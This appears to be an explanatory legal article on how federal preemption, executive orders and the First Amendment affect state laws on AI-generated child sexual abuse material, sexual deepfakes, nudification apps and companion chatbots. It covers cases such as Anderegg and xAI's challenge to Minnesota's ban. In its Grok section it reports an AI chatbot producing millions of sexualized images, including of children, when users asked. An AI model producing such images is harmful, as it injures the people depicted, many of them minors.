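# Federal preemption of state AI laws and its effect on child-safety deepfake statutes

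## How federal law can override state law

Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It has become a central issue in the dispute over who regulates artificial intelligence in the United States. Congress has passed no general AI statute, and states have acted instead. The law firm Ropes & Gray counted 38 states that adopted AI legislation in 2025 alone. Since that year, the White House and several members of Congress have tried to block, discourage or replace state AI laws. Most of the proposals contain a promise to leave alone laws that protect children, including many state statutes against AI-generated sexual images. The effect of that promise depends on whether it is backed by a statute, a regulation, a lawsuit or a presidential order, because each affects state law very differently.

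### Express, field and conflict preemption

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to follow it, whatever their own state's law provides. The clause doesn't specify when a federal law displaces a state one, and most preemption cases are disputes over that question. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer from Congress's nonpartisan research service, sorts the Supreme Court's answers into two categories. Preemption is express when Congress states the override in the law's text, and implied when a court infers it from the federal law's structure and purpose. Implied preemption includes field preemption and conflict preemption.

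*Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), a Supreme Court case about a weedkiller label, illustrates express preemption. Federal pesticide law bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. John Durnell sued the maker of the weedkiller Roundup in Missouri for failing to warn him of a cancer risk, and a jury awarded him more than $1 million. The Supreme Court held that the federal clause blocked his claim. The Environmental Protection Agency had approved the label without a cancer warning, so a state-law duty to add one differed from the federal duty. The Court also noted that a state could still ban the product, because the clause covers labels and packaging and leaves sale and use to the states.

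The reach of an express preemption clause depends on its exact wording. Congress barred states from enforcing laws "related to" airline prices, routes or services, and the Court read that phrase broadly enough to stop states from policing airfare advertising. The federal railroad safety statute is narrower, displacing state rules only once there is a federal regulation "covering" the same subject. Federal speed limits blocked a claim that a train had been going too fast, but federal rules on grade crossings did not block a claim over inadequate warning devices at the same crossing. The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), in *The Inconsistent State of U.S. Tech Policy*, warns that several children's safety and privacy bills have used the broader kind of wording, which could displace any state law that touches the same subject.

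Field preemption arises where federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that a court concludes Congress left no room for state law. It requires neither an express preemption clause nor a conflict between the two laws. The standard example is the registration of foreign nationals. In 1941 the Supreme Court rejected a Pennsylvania law that made foreigners register with the state and carry a card. In 2012 it rejected an Arizona law that made it a state crime to break the federal registration rule, even though the Arizona law matched federal law. Because the consequences are so sweeping, courts are slow to find that Congress has occupied a field, and a long and detailed federal scheme alone is not enough. AI has no comparable federal scheme, so for now field preemption offers little to opponents of state AI laws.

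Conflict preemption overrides state laws that conflict with federal law. One form of conflict is impossibility, where nobody could obey both laws. In the Supreme Court's hypothetical example, federal law forbids the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil, and a state forbids the sale of those with less than 8%. Growers could not lawfully sell any avocados in that state, so the federal rule would override the state's. The Court has also applied impossibility to generic drugs, whose makers must by federal law use the same label as the brand-name version. It blocked state lawsuits that faulted generic makers for not adding a warning. It rejected the argument that the makers could have obeyed both laws by not selling the drug, because that argument would defeat nearly every impossibility claim. The Court allowed a similar suit against a brand-name maker because brand-name makers may strengthen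 their labels on their own.

Federal law can also override a state law that obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, even when a company could obey both. Lawyers call this obstacle preemption, and the best-known case concerns airbags. The Department of Transportation had let carmakers choose among several kinds of automatic restraint, to hold down costs and give drivers time to accept airbags. When a plaintiff sued Honda over a car with no driver's airbag, the Supreme Court held in 2000 that federal law barred the suit because it would undo that choice. In 2011 the Court allowed a suit over the type of rear seatbelt in a Mazda. Federal rules gave carmakers a choice there too, but for fairly minor reasons of design and cost.

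Obstacle preemption is the most disputed form. It requires judges to identify a purpose that may not appear in a statute's text, and Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have called on the Court to abandon it. It is also the form that matters most for state AI laws now, since Ropes & Gray expects the Trump administration to rely on it. The firm thinks this will be difficult because there is no federal AI framework for the state laws to obstruct, and Congress has twice declined to override them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and lawmakers later left related language out of the annual defense bill, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026).

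Courts sometimes apply a presumption against preemption. In areas that states have traditionally governed, federal law displaces state law only if Congress clearly meant it to. Crime and child safety are well within these areas, so the presumption should help state statutes on sexual images. But Adkins and colleagues show that the Supreme Court has invoked the presumption inconsistently, and since a 2016 decision several federal appeals courts have stopped applying it to express preemption clauses.

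A state law binds companies until a court rules that federal law preempts it. A company can raise preemption as a defense when a state tries to punish it, or sue state officials before they enforce the law. One state can also sue another. The federal government can join any of these cases to support the argument for preemption, or bring its own suit against the state.

### Floors, ceilings and exceptions

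A federal statute that overrides state law must also set how far states may still regulate. A federal floor sets a minimum but lets states protect more. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states may require employers to pay more, and many do. A federal ceiling is a standard that states may not exceed. The federal pesticide label is a ceiling, because Missouri could not require a stronger warning.

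According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), the KIDS Act, a package of bills on protecting minors online, would set minimum federal standards and override state laws only where they conflict with the Act. It would probably override a state law that prohibited gaming platforms from limiting users' financial transactions, but a state law that gave parents more control over a child's account than it requires might well stand.

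When a federal law sets only a floor, or minimum standard, someone must still decide whether a state law protects people better. Some older statutes assign that decision to an agency. Under the federal law on telephone billing, for example, the Federal Trade Commission determines whether a state law is inconsistent with the federal one, and it may not find an inconsistency where the state law gives consumers greater protection. Without such a provision, courts would ordinarily decide.

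A savings clause, usually called a carve-out in political debate, lists the state laws that a federal statute leaves in force. The KIDS Act has one for state contract, tort and product liability law, and AI preemption proposals commonly have one for child safety. In the airbag case, however, federal law preempted the lawsuit despite a savings clause.

Savings clauses in AI bills may also spare generally applicable laws, such as fraud law, which cover conduct whatever the technology. The distinction has some precedent. In 2015 the Court let state antitrust claims proceed against natural gas pipelines, even though federal law occupies the field of interstate gas wholesaling, because antitrust law applies to all businesses and was not aimed at pipelines. By similar reasoning, a state law against sharing anyone's intimate images without consent would be less likely to be preempted than a law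 covering only AI-generated images, even though both might punish the same act.

A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing certain kinds of laws for a set number of years. Congress can impose one without replacing the state laws with a federal rule, but that raises a constitutional problem, because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not issue orders to state legislatures. The Court therefore held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that a valid preemption clause must work as a regulation of private parties. The airline statute passes this test because, although it is worded like a command to the states, in substance it gives airlines a federal right to do business subject only to federal limits. A moratorium on state AI laws would similarly have to be read as giving AI companies a right.

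### What a president can do by order

An executive order is the president's instruction to federal officials, not a statute. The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, federal laws and treaties, but does not mention presidential orders. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court considered whether a presidential memorandum could override state law. The International Court of Justice had ruled in favor of 51 Mexican nationals whom American states had convicted without telling them of their right to contact their consulate, and President George W. Bush had instructed state courts to give effect to the ruling. Texas courts refused because state law limited repeat petitions from prisoners. The Supreme Court sided with Texas, holding that neither the international judgment nor the memorandum was federal law that could preempt the state's rules.

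Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, reaches the same conclusion about the order on state AI laws that President Trump signed in December 2025. Bullock, who works at the legal think tank LawAI, writes that the order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". A federal regulation, by contrast, can preempt a state law, as Sehgal (2026) explained in a briefing for Vermont's legislature, but the agency issuing it generally needs authority from Congress both to regulate the subject and to displace state rules. The Environmental Protection Agency had such authority over pesticide labels. The order asks the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI, but Bullock doubts that the commission has comparable authority.

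Within those limits, an executive order can still direct the Justice Department to sue a state. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, points out that such an order gives the department no new legal powers, so any suit must rest on existing law.

An executive order can also tell agencies to attach conditions to state grants, within the limits of the statutes that authorize them. When the Department of Transportation tried in 2025 to make its grants depend on cooperation with immigration enforcement, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the department had exceeded its statutory authority and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause. Even if a condition is legally doubtful, a state that badly needs the money may drop a bill before a court rules.

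Finally, a president can direct agencies to begin writing rules or policy statements and have White House staff draft a bill, which has no legal effect unless Congress enacts it. The December 2025 order uses all of these methods. Almost a year later, the trade publication Broadband Breakfast, in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), listed the main attempts to override state AI laws as that order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which was a statute.

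### The images and the apps

A sexual deepfake is a realistic synthetic or altered image, video or recording that shows an identifiable adult or child in sexual content. The person need not have posed for it, because the face can come from an ordinary social media photo.

AI-generated CSAM is child sexual abuse material made or altered with AI. It may show a child who does not exist or a real child, in which case it can also be a sexual deepfake. Many statutes still use the older term "child pornography" for CSAM.

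A nudification service is an app, site or feature that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude image. A state law can target the company that offers the service, the user who makes or shares the image, or both. A law that targets the company looks more like the AI product regulation that federal proposals would restrict.

### Main events

- **May 2025:** The House passes a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
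- **July 2025:** The Senate removes the moratorium from the bill.
- **December 2025:** President Trump signs the executive order on state AI laws.
- **March 2026:** The White House publishes its legislative framework for a national AI standard.
- **June 2026:** The House passes the KIDS Act.
- **July 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act, a bill on AI developers.
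- **January 2027:** Democrats are due to take control of the House.

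## What state laws on sexual deepfakes and children's safety require

State laws on sexual deepfakes and children's safety differ most in whom they regulate. Some punish people who make, keep or share an image, while others put duties on companies that run nudification services, host users' posts or operate chatbots. The laws on companies are more exposed to preemption, even though both kinds may count as "child safety".

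| Kind of law | Whom it binds | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes involving AI-generated CSAM | Anyone who makes, possesses or shares it | North Dakota House Bill 1386 | Law since April 2025 |
| Crimes and civil claims for sexual deepfakes | Mainly people who share them | North Dakota's statute on sexually expressive images | In force |
| Bans on nudification services | Operators and advertisers | Minnesota House File 1606 | In force August 2026, halted in October |
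| Duties to remove images | Platforms that host users' posts | Florida's "Brooke's Law" | Enacted 2025 |
| Duties on companion chatbots | Chatbot operators | California Senate Bill 243 | In force since January 2026 |
| Child-safety duties on model developers | Companies that build AI models | Utah House Bill 286 | Proposed in 2026 |

### Crimes and lawsuits against individuals

Possessing sexual images of children was a crime long before generative AI, but many statutes were written for photographs and videos of real children. Most states have responded by amending those statutes. Arizona punishes an AI-generated image only if it depicts an actual minor, while Texas also covers invented children, according to *Explicit Images*, a table of state laws from Washington University's law school. Alabama's 2024 amendment covers "virtually indistinguishable depictions", however they are made, according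 to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*.

The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1386* (2025) took the broader approach, redefining "minor" to include a computer-generated image that appears to depict someone under 18. Knowingly possessing such an image showing sexual conduct, while knowing what it contains, is a class C felony, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offense becomes a class B felony, with a maximum of ten years, if it involves at least 20 images, violence, bestiality, or a child who is under 12 or has not reached puberty, or if the person has an earlier conviction for an offense that requires registration.

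The new definition of "minor" applies to the whole chapter of the state code on sexual performances by children, so it affects making and sharing as well. Under that chapter, knowingly producing or promoting an obscene performance that includes sexual conduct by a minor is a class A felony, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Sexual Exploitation* (2026), a memo from the legislature's research staff. State prosecutors bring the charges. The bill passed the House 92 to 2 and the Senate without opposition, and it became law in April 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 1386*, a bill-tracking page. The bill's coverage of invented children is the part most open to a First Amendment challenge.

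House Bill 1386 exempts internet providers, cloud companies and online services from liability under the possession offense for content "provided by another person". This covers a company that only stores a user's file, but it is less clear whether the exemption covers a company whose own model produced the image at a user's request.

Most state laws on AI-generated CSAM share this focus on the user. In *Well, At Least the Anti-States’ Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws*, about the December 2025 executive order, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn wrote that these laws "target AI models' outputs, not the models themselves", and so do little to hamper AI companies. She added that legislatures were starting to target nudification services too.

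CSAM statutes do not protect adults, so states also have laws on intimate images shared without consent. North Dakota's applies to victims of any age. Distributing a sexually expressive image is a class A misdemeanor, punishable by up to 360 days in jail, if the distributor intends to harm or humiliate the person shown or if that person, or a parent or guardian, has given notice not to distribute it. Creating or possessing an image without consent is also a crime if it was created secretly. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1351* (2025) defines the images as "real, altered, or computer-generated", so the law covers deepfakes.

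The victim can sue as well as report the crime. According to the North Dakota Legislative Council, a court may award economic and noneconomic damages or a sum fixed by statute, along with any money the defendant made from the image. It may also award exemplary damages and legal fees, and order the defendant to stop.

The intent requirement weakens North Dakota's offense. Someone who shares a fake without meaning to humiliate the person, and before any notice arrives, has not committed the distribution crime. Michigan's 2025 law is stricter, prohibiting the making of AI-generated sexual imagery of a person without written consent, with penalties up to a felony, according to 404 Media's *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now*.

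States also differ in whether they single out AI. North Dakota put real and fake images under one definition, and California extended its existing law on intimate images to AI-generated ones. In 2023 the Minnesota Legislature passed a separate statute, *Chapter 58--H.F.No. 1370*, which created a crime and a civil claim specifically for sexual deepfakes. The North Dakota and California laws are closer to being generally applicable.

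### Bans on nudification services

Laws that punish individual users do little to stop others from using the same tool. In a federal lawsuit filed in New Jersey in late 2025, a 16-year-old alleges that classmates used the service ClothOff to make fake nudes of her from Instagram photos taken when she was 14. She sued the company that allegedly runs ClothOff and ten similar services, according to *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, a 2026 article from the National Association of Attorneys General. She says she cannot tell how far the images have spread.

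Minnesota was the first state to ban nudification services outright. According to *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), the state House's official summary of the law, anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program may not let users nudify an image or video with it or do so on a user's behalf. The law also bans advertising such a service. It exempts tools that require real technical or artistic skill from the user, which should protect ordinary photo editors.

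The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the money goes to a fund for crime victims. A service with a thousand unlawful uses could face $500 million in fines, far more than an individual offender would pay. People shown in the images can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees. Minnesota courts can hear the case if either side lives in the state.

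The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* protects people who are identifiable, either from the image itself or from personal information displayed with it. The ban would not cover an image of a wholly invented child, which would have to be addressed under the state's CSAM statute instead.

Texas and California have also passed laws aimed at operators of nudification services, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* (2026). *State Online Safety Landscape 2025* (2025), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that laws on CSAM and nonconsensual deepfakes often place liability on websites when the real problem is the people who create and distribute the images. That objection is stronger for a site that unknowingly hosts a fake than for a service built to make them. General-purpose image generators fall between the two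 and are harder to judge, as the Grok episode showed.

### The Grok images and the states' response

Grok is an AI chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, built into the social network X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of Grok's images that users prompted it to produce three million sexualized images over eleven days in December 2025 and January 2026, about 23,000 of them of children. NAAG repeats the estimate and describes the 23,000 as CSAM. But the Center included images of people in underwear or swimwear, a broader category than most of the statutes use, so a court could treat considerably fewer as CSAM.

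Thirty-five attorneys general from both parties wrote to xAI, asking it to remove the images, suspend the users responsible and make sure that its new safeguards did more than put the feature behind a paywall. In January 2026, California's attorney general opened an investigation and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter.

Governor Tim Walz signed Minnesota's ban on nudification technology on May 7, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Minnesota signed Act prohibiting access to nudification technology*, and it took effect on August 1. Legislators had introduced it in February 2025, well before the Grok images. It would cover only some of those images, because it applies where a tool adds a realistic "intimate part" that the original image did not show. An edit that put someone in a bikini would probably be lawful.

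xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27. The case is a First Amendment challenge, and AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page that tracks lawsuits against state AI laws, lists no preemption claim. The trial court refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the signing to sue. On October 2 a federal appeals court halted the ban while the suit goes on, as reported in Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The strictest state law on nudification was therefore in force for about two months.

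### Duties on platforms, chatbots and model developers

Florida and Utah both require platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images on request, according to MultiState. Florida's statute, Brooke's Law, gave platforms until the end of 2025 to set up a process for requests. They must remove an altered sexual image within 48 hours of a valid request, and failing to do so counts as an unfair or deceptive trade practice under state law.

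Congress has since created a similar duty nationwide through the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Since May 19, 2026, covered platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a verified request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule. The act does not let victims sue for damages. The DEFIANCE Act, which would, has passed the Senate twice but never reached the House floor, according to Route Fifty's *Minnesota passes the nation’s first ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Victims who want compensation therefore still have to rely mostly on state law.

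Laws on companion chatbots address conversations more than images. California's Senate Bill 243 was one of the first. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI, watch for users who show signs of suicidal thinking and direct them to help. They must also filter out sexually explicit content for minors, as described in PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026). The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025 also requires operators to remind minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. These extra protections apply only when the operator knows that the user is a minor, and the law does not require operators to check ages. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

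Washington State's House Bill 2225 also requires disclosure, and it prohibits chatbots from generating sexually explicit or otherwise harmful content for minors. Its sponsor, Representative Lisa Callan, said she would have preferred a national rule but that the state could not wait for one.

These laws affect a large share of teenagers. In spring 2025, the children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. It found that 72% had used AI companions and a third had used them for social interaction or emotional support. The 72% includes teenagers who had tried a companion only once, so it measures exposure to these products rather than how many users they harm.

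Child-safety duties for companies that build AI models are much less developed. The most prominent attempt, Utah House Bill 286, would have required large developers to publish plans for protecting children, but the White House opposed it. Some developers already have duties under other laws because they also run chatbots that use their models, as OpenAI does.

Any duty to test models for this risk would also face a legal obstacle. NAAG points out that federal law prohibits producing or possessing CSAM regardless of intent, with no exception for research. A developer might therefore commit a crime if its model generated the material during a test, even if the test was meant to prevent that. States could not fix this alone, because a state exemption would not protect anyone from federal prosecution.

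### How many states have these laws

MultiState, a government relations firm that tracks state legislation, counted 48 states in June 2026 with laws on nonconsensual deepfakes, AI-generated CSAM or both. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* counted 46 on January 9, 2026, including 18 with laws on both subjects. Nearly every state therefore has a law targeting individuals, but a state in either count may protect only children or only adults.

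Twenty-eight states had banned the creation of AI-generated CSAM by January 2026, according to a MultiState figure cited in Emma Davis's *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images* (2026). The material may be illegal in more states, because courts can sometimes apply older statutes to it. In August 2025, 404 Media called Michigan the 48th state with a deepfake law, but that total covers all deepfake laws, including those on elections.

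Laws that regulate companies are far less common. Minnesota has the only outright ban on nudification services that MultiState reports, though Texas and California also target operators. MultiState cites Florida and Utah as examples of states that impose removal duties. The available total for chatbots counts bills, most of which were only proposals. The National Conference of State Legislatures found 464 bills since 2025, in 49 states and the District of Columbia, on chatbot safeguards and on AI in areas such as health care.

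### What the harm figures measure

The most quoted figure on AI and child abuse comes from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the nonprofit that runs the CyberTipline. US law requires companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline when they become aware of it. Reports connected to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. The more than twentyfold rise in reports from 2024 to 2025 does not measure growth in the number of AI-generated images.

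About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had been scanning the data it used to train its AI models. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports from companies in the first half of the year, and none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon's software used hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, to compare files with a database of known CSAM, and Amazon ticked a box marked "Generative AI" when it reported a match. Many of the matched files were probably not CSAM, since Amazon had deliberately set the matching to be over-inclusive.

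The reporting form made the confusion worse, because companies may tick the same box for a newly made image, a user's attempt to make one or an old photograph in training data. Amazon's reports also omitted the files and their hashes, so NCMEC could not work out what the files showed. When asked about this, Amazon said it had told NCMEC in 2024 that it would lack the information to make its reports actionable, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

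Without Amazon, about 400,000 reports remain, roughly six times the total for 2024. NCMEC divided them as follows:

| What the 2025 report concerned | Reports | Share of 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ | 0.5% |
| Attempts to generate it by uploading a file with a text prompt | 30,000+ | 2% |
| Use of AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, with no text prompt included | 145,000+ | 10% |
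| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000+ | 1% |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000+ | 0.2% |
| Too little information to tell | 133,000+ | 9% |

The category closest to newly made images is the second smallest, at about 0.5%, and it combines generation with possession. Some of the uploads and attempts may also have produced new images. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* combines these categories to count more than 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" the material, or about 12% of the total. Even if every report with too little information also involved a new image, the share would be only about a fifth.

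NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that submitted files had labeled only about 11,000 that way. The 158,000 files are still a small share of the total, since companies sent NCMEC 61.8 million files of all kinds in 2025 alone. NCMEC has also identified more than 275 victims of AI-generated CSAM, and many of the offenders had direct access to the child.

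More recent evidence suggests that the problem is growing. The IWF, a British hotline that finds and removes child abuse images, found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Its total is a better measure than the American reports because it counts images, though it also depends on how much the IWF's analysts search. The media organization Indicator has tracked 23 cases of deepfake abuse in American schools since 2023, according to Route Fifty. That is almost certainly a large undercount, because many cases never become public.

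Lawmakers have mostly used the headline number. Pfefferkorn noted that publicity for a US Senate bill cited the early 2025 surge as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate. In May 2026, months after Amazon's explanation came out, the North Dakota Legislative Council gave legislators the 1.5 million figure without mentioning Amazon.

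## Limits that the First Amendment and existing federal law already set

A state deepfake law can fail in court even if Congress never passes an AI preemption bill. The First Amendment limits states as well as Congress, so a judge can strike down a state law that punishes protected speech. Existing federal statutes can also displace state law, most importantly Section 230, which shields online services from most liability for what others post. A child-safety carve-out in a new federal bill would not solve either problem, because it would limit only what that bill overrides. Pfefferkorn expected the December 2025 executive order to leave state laws on AI-generated CSAM alone, but noted that Section 230 or the First Amendment might still defeat some state AI laws.

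### Real children and invented children

The First Amendment protects most images, including offensive ones, but the Supreme Court has held that it does not protect CSAM. Whether an AI-generated image falls under that exception depends mainly on whether it shows a real child. This distinction comes from four Supreme Court decisions. A federal appeals court reviewed most of them in a 2026 opinion on AI images, *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (reprinted by Law.co).

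*New York v. Ferber* (1982) concerned a man who sold sexual films of boys to an undercover police officer. The Court ruled that states may ban the distribution of sexual material made with children even if it is not obscene. It reasoned that making the films abuses children, that the films are a permanent record that harms them again as it circulates, and that sales give people a reason to make more.

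*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended the rule to private possession. The Court had held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a state cannot punish someone for keeping obscene films at home. In *Osborne*, it refused to apply *Stanley* to a man who kept sexual photographs of adolescents, because Ohio was trying to protect the victims and destroy the market, not to control what he thought.

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a 1996 federal ban on images that appeared to show a minor in sexual conduct, even if no child took part. Such images record no crime and producing them harms no child, so the reasoning of *Ferber* and *Osborne* did not apply. The ban also covered material that was not obscene.

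Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Court upheld the act's ban on offering or requesting CSAM. The case concerned only that ban, although the North Dakota Legislative Council describes the decision as upholding the act. The Court ruled that such offers have no First Amendment protection, even if the person making them has no images, but that people may offer simulated images if they present them as simulated. *Williams* therefore helps prosecutors against someone who passes off AI images as real CSAM, but much less against someone who is open about using AI.

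The 2002 decision left in place a separate, unchallenged federal ban on altered photographs of real children, and the Court remarked that these images "implicate the interests of real children". Appeals courts in the Second, Sixth and Eighth Circuits have since applied federal CSAM law to altered images of identifiable minors. In the Second Circuit's 2011 case, a man had put girls' heads on the bodies of adult women in sexual images. He had not abused the girls to make the pictures, so the court relied instead on the harm to their reputations and mental health.

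A nudified photo of a classmate does the same kind of harm. State laws that protect identifiable children therefore have solid support in the case law, although the Supreme Court has not decided the point. State laws that also cover invented children, such as those of North Dakota and Texas, have much less support, and for those children states have to rely mainly on obscenity law.

### Obscenity and the *Anderegg* case

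Obscene material has no First Amendment protection, whoever it shows. Under the test from *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if it meets three conditions. The average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex. It shows sexual conduct that state law specifically defines, in a patently offensive way. And it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Congress relied on this exception in 2003 when it banned obscene images of minors, including minors who do not exist.

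Federal prosecutors have used this ban successfully. The Eighth Circuit, which includes Minnesota and North Dakota, rejected a challenge from a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images, according to Hall Approved's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*. The court held that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images of children, real or fictional. In June 2026, a jury in Springfield, Missouri, took about 50 minutes to convict a man who had used an AI image site to depict female celebrities as abused minors, according to the Justice Department (2026). The jury also convicted him of receiving CSAM of real children.

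When an image depicts no real child, prosecutors must prove obscenity in each case, which they don't have to do for images of real children. A state statute that leaves out this requirement is open to a First Amendment challenge. North Dakota's possession offense covers any image of sexual conduct by a computer-generated minor, whether or not the image is obscene. Photorealistic sexual images of young children would very probably be obscene, but a defendant with a drawing of some artistic merit could argue that *Free Speech Coalition* protects it.

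The government may be unable to punish someone for possessing even obscene images if the person only keeps them at home. The Seventh Circuit reached that result in *United States v. Anderegg* on August 25, 2026. According to the government, Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, used the AI image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make hundreds of sexualized images of young children, and an Instagram account linked to him sent such images to a minor. Prosecutors charged him with producing and distributing obscene images, transferring them to a minor, and possessing them. They conceded that the images did not show any actual child and could not be linked to one.

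The appeals court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. It started from *Stanley*, which protects the possession of obscene material at home. The government replied that Anderegg's computer and software had crossed state lines, but the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly done so too. Nor could the government use *Osborne*, which covers only images of real children. It therefore needed another reason strong enough to override *Stanley*, and offered four:

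- offenders could use the images to groom children;
- the images could normalize abuse;
- a ban would shrink the market for real CSAM;
- AI images are becoming so realistic that it is hard to prove when a child is real.

The Supreme Court had rejected essentially the same arguments in 2002. The appeals judges had misgivings about applying that decision to current technology, but wrote that only the Supreme Court could change it.

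Better evidence could revive the first two arguments, because the 2002 decision left room for proof of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse. The government offered no new proof, and the judges read the research themselves and found it inconclusive. The fourth argument has gained the most force since 2002. Justice Thomas anticipated it then, writing that the government might have a compelling interest in regulating some lawful images if technology made it impossible to prosecute people for real ones. Two of the three judges in *Anderegg* wrote separately that they would benefit from the Supreme Court's guidance.

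In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, published in November by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Calvert (2026) also called on the Supreme Court to clarify the law. The government had until November 23 to ask the Court to take the case, unless it first sought a rehearing or an extension. The three other charges against Anderegg survived the motion to dismiss.

The decision binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. State courts don't have to follow it, but they must follow *Stanley* and *Free Speech Coalition*. A state charge is therefore weakest when it rests only on keeping images of invented children at home, and stronger when the defendant made, received or shared them. In 2019 the Eighth Circuit upheld the same federal possession ban, but its ruling does not directly conflict with *Anderegg* because it rejected a facial challenge, which attacks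 a law as a whole, while *Anderegg* concerned one man's possession in his own home.

### First Amendment rulings on state deepfake laws

Many sexual deepfakes of adults are neither CSAM nor obscene, so laws against them usually have to pass one of two tests. A law that restricts speech because of its content faces strict scrutiny and must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. A law that does not depend on content faces intermediate scrutiny and must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. States successfully defend far more laws under intermediate scrutiny.

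The clearest court defeats for state deepfake laws so far involve elections. In August 2025, John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, permanently barred California from enforcing AB 2839 against the people who had sued over it, according to Legal Insurrection's *California’s “Deepfake” Election Ad Ban Is Unconstitutional, Federal Court Rules* (2025). The law let any viewer of "materially deceptive" election content sue for damages. Mendez found that it discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. In January 2026, a federal judge struck down a similar Hawaii law, Act 191, because it restricted political speech based on content and speaker, according to The Washington Times (2026).

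Minnesota's election deepfake law, which makes it a crime in certain circumstances to spread a deepfake shortly before an election, has survived so far for a procedural reason. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit refused to block it in *Kohls v. Ellison* (The Volokh Conspiracy, *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*, 2026). A state representative who opposed the law had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026), and the court concluded that the delay undercut any claim of urgency.

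These cases are an imperfect guide to sexual deepfakes, because political speech receives the strongest protection and a state has a better case for protecting someone's sexual privacy than for policing campaign videos. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's ban on sharing real intimate images without consent under strict scrutiny. A ban on sharing fakes can draw on similar reasoning, although the state would have to show that a fake causes comparable harm.

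Minnesota's ban on nudification services is harder to defend because it covers the tool as well as the person who shares the image. District Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the ban mainly because xAI had delayed suing, but in his September 4 ruling he also found that the public interest favored the state "steeply", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) noted. He then declined to suspend the law during the appeal, according to Miller's *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (2026), but the appeals court later suspended it.

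In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argued that xAI was not speaking for First Amendment purposes when it provided its image generator, Grok Imagine, and that a state may regulate what a tool does. It compared nudification technology to lock picks, whose sale expresses nothing. On that view, intermediate scrutiny applies.

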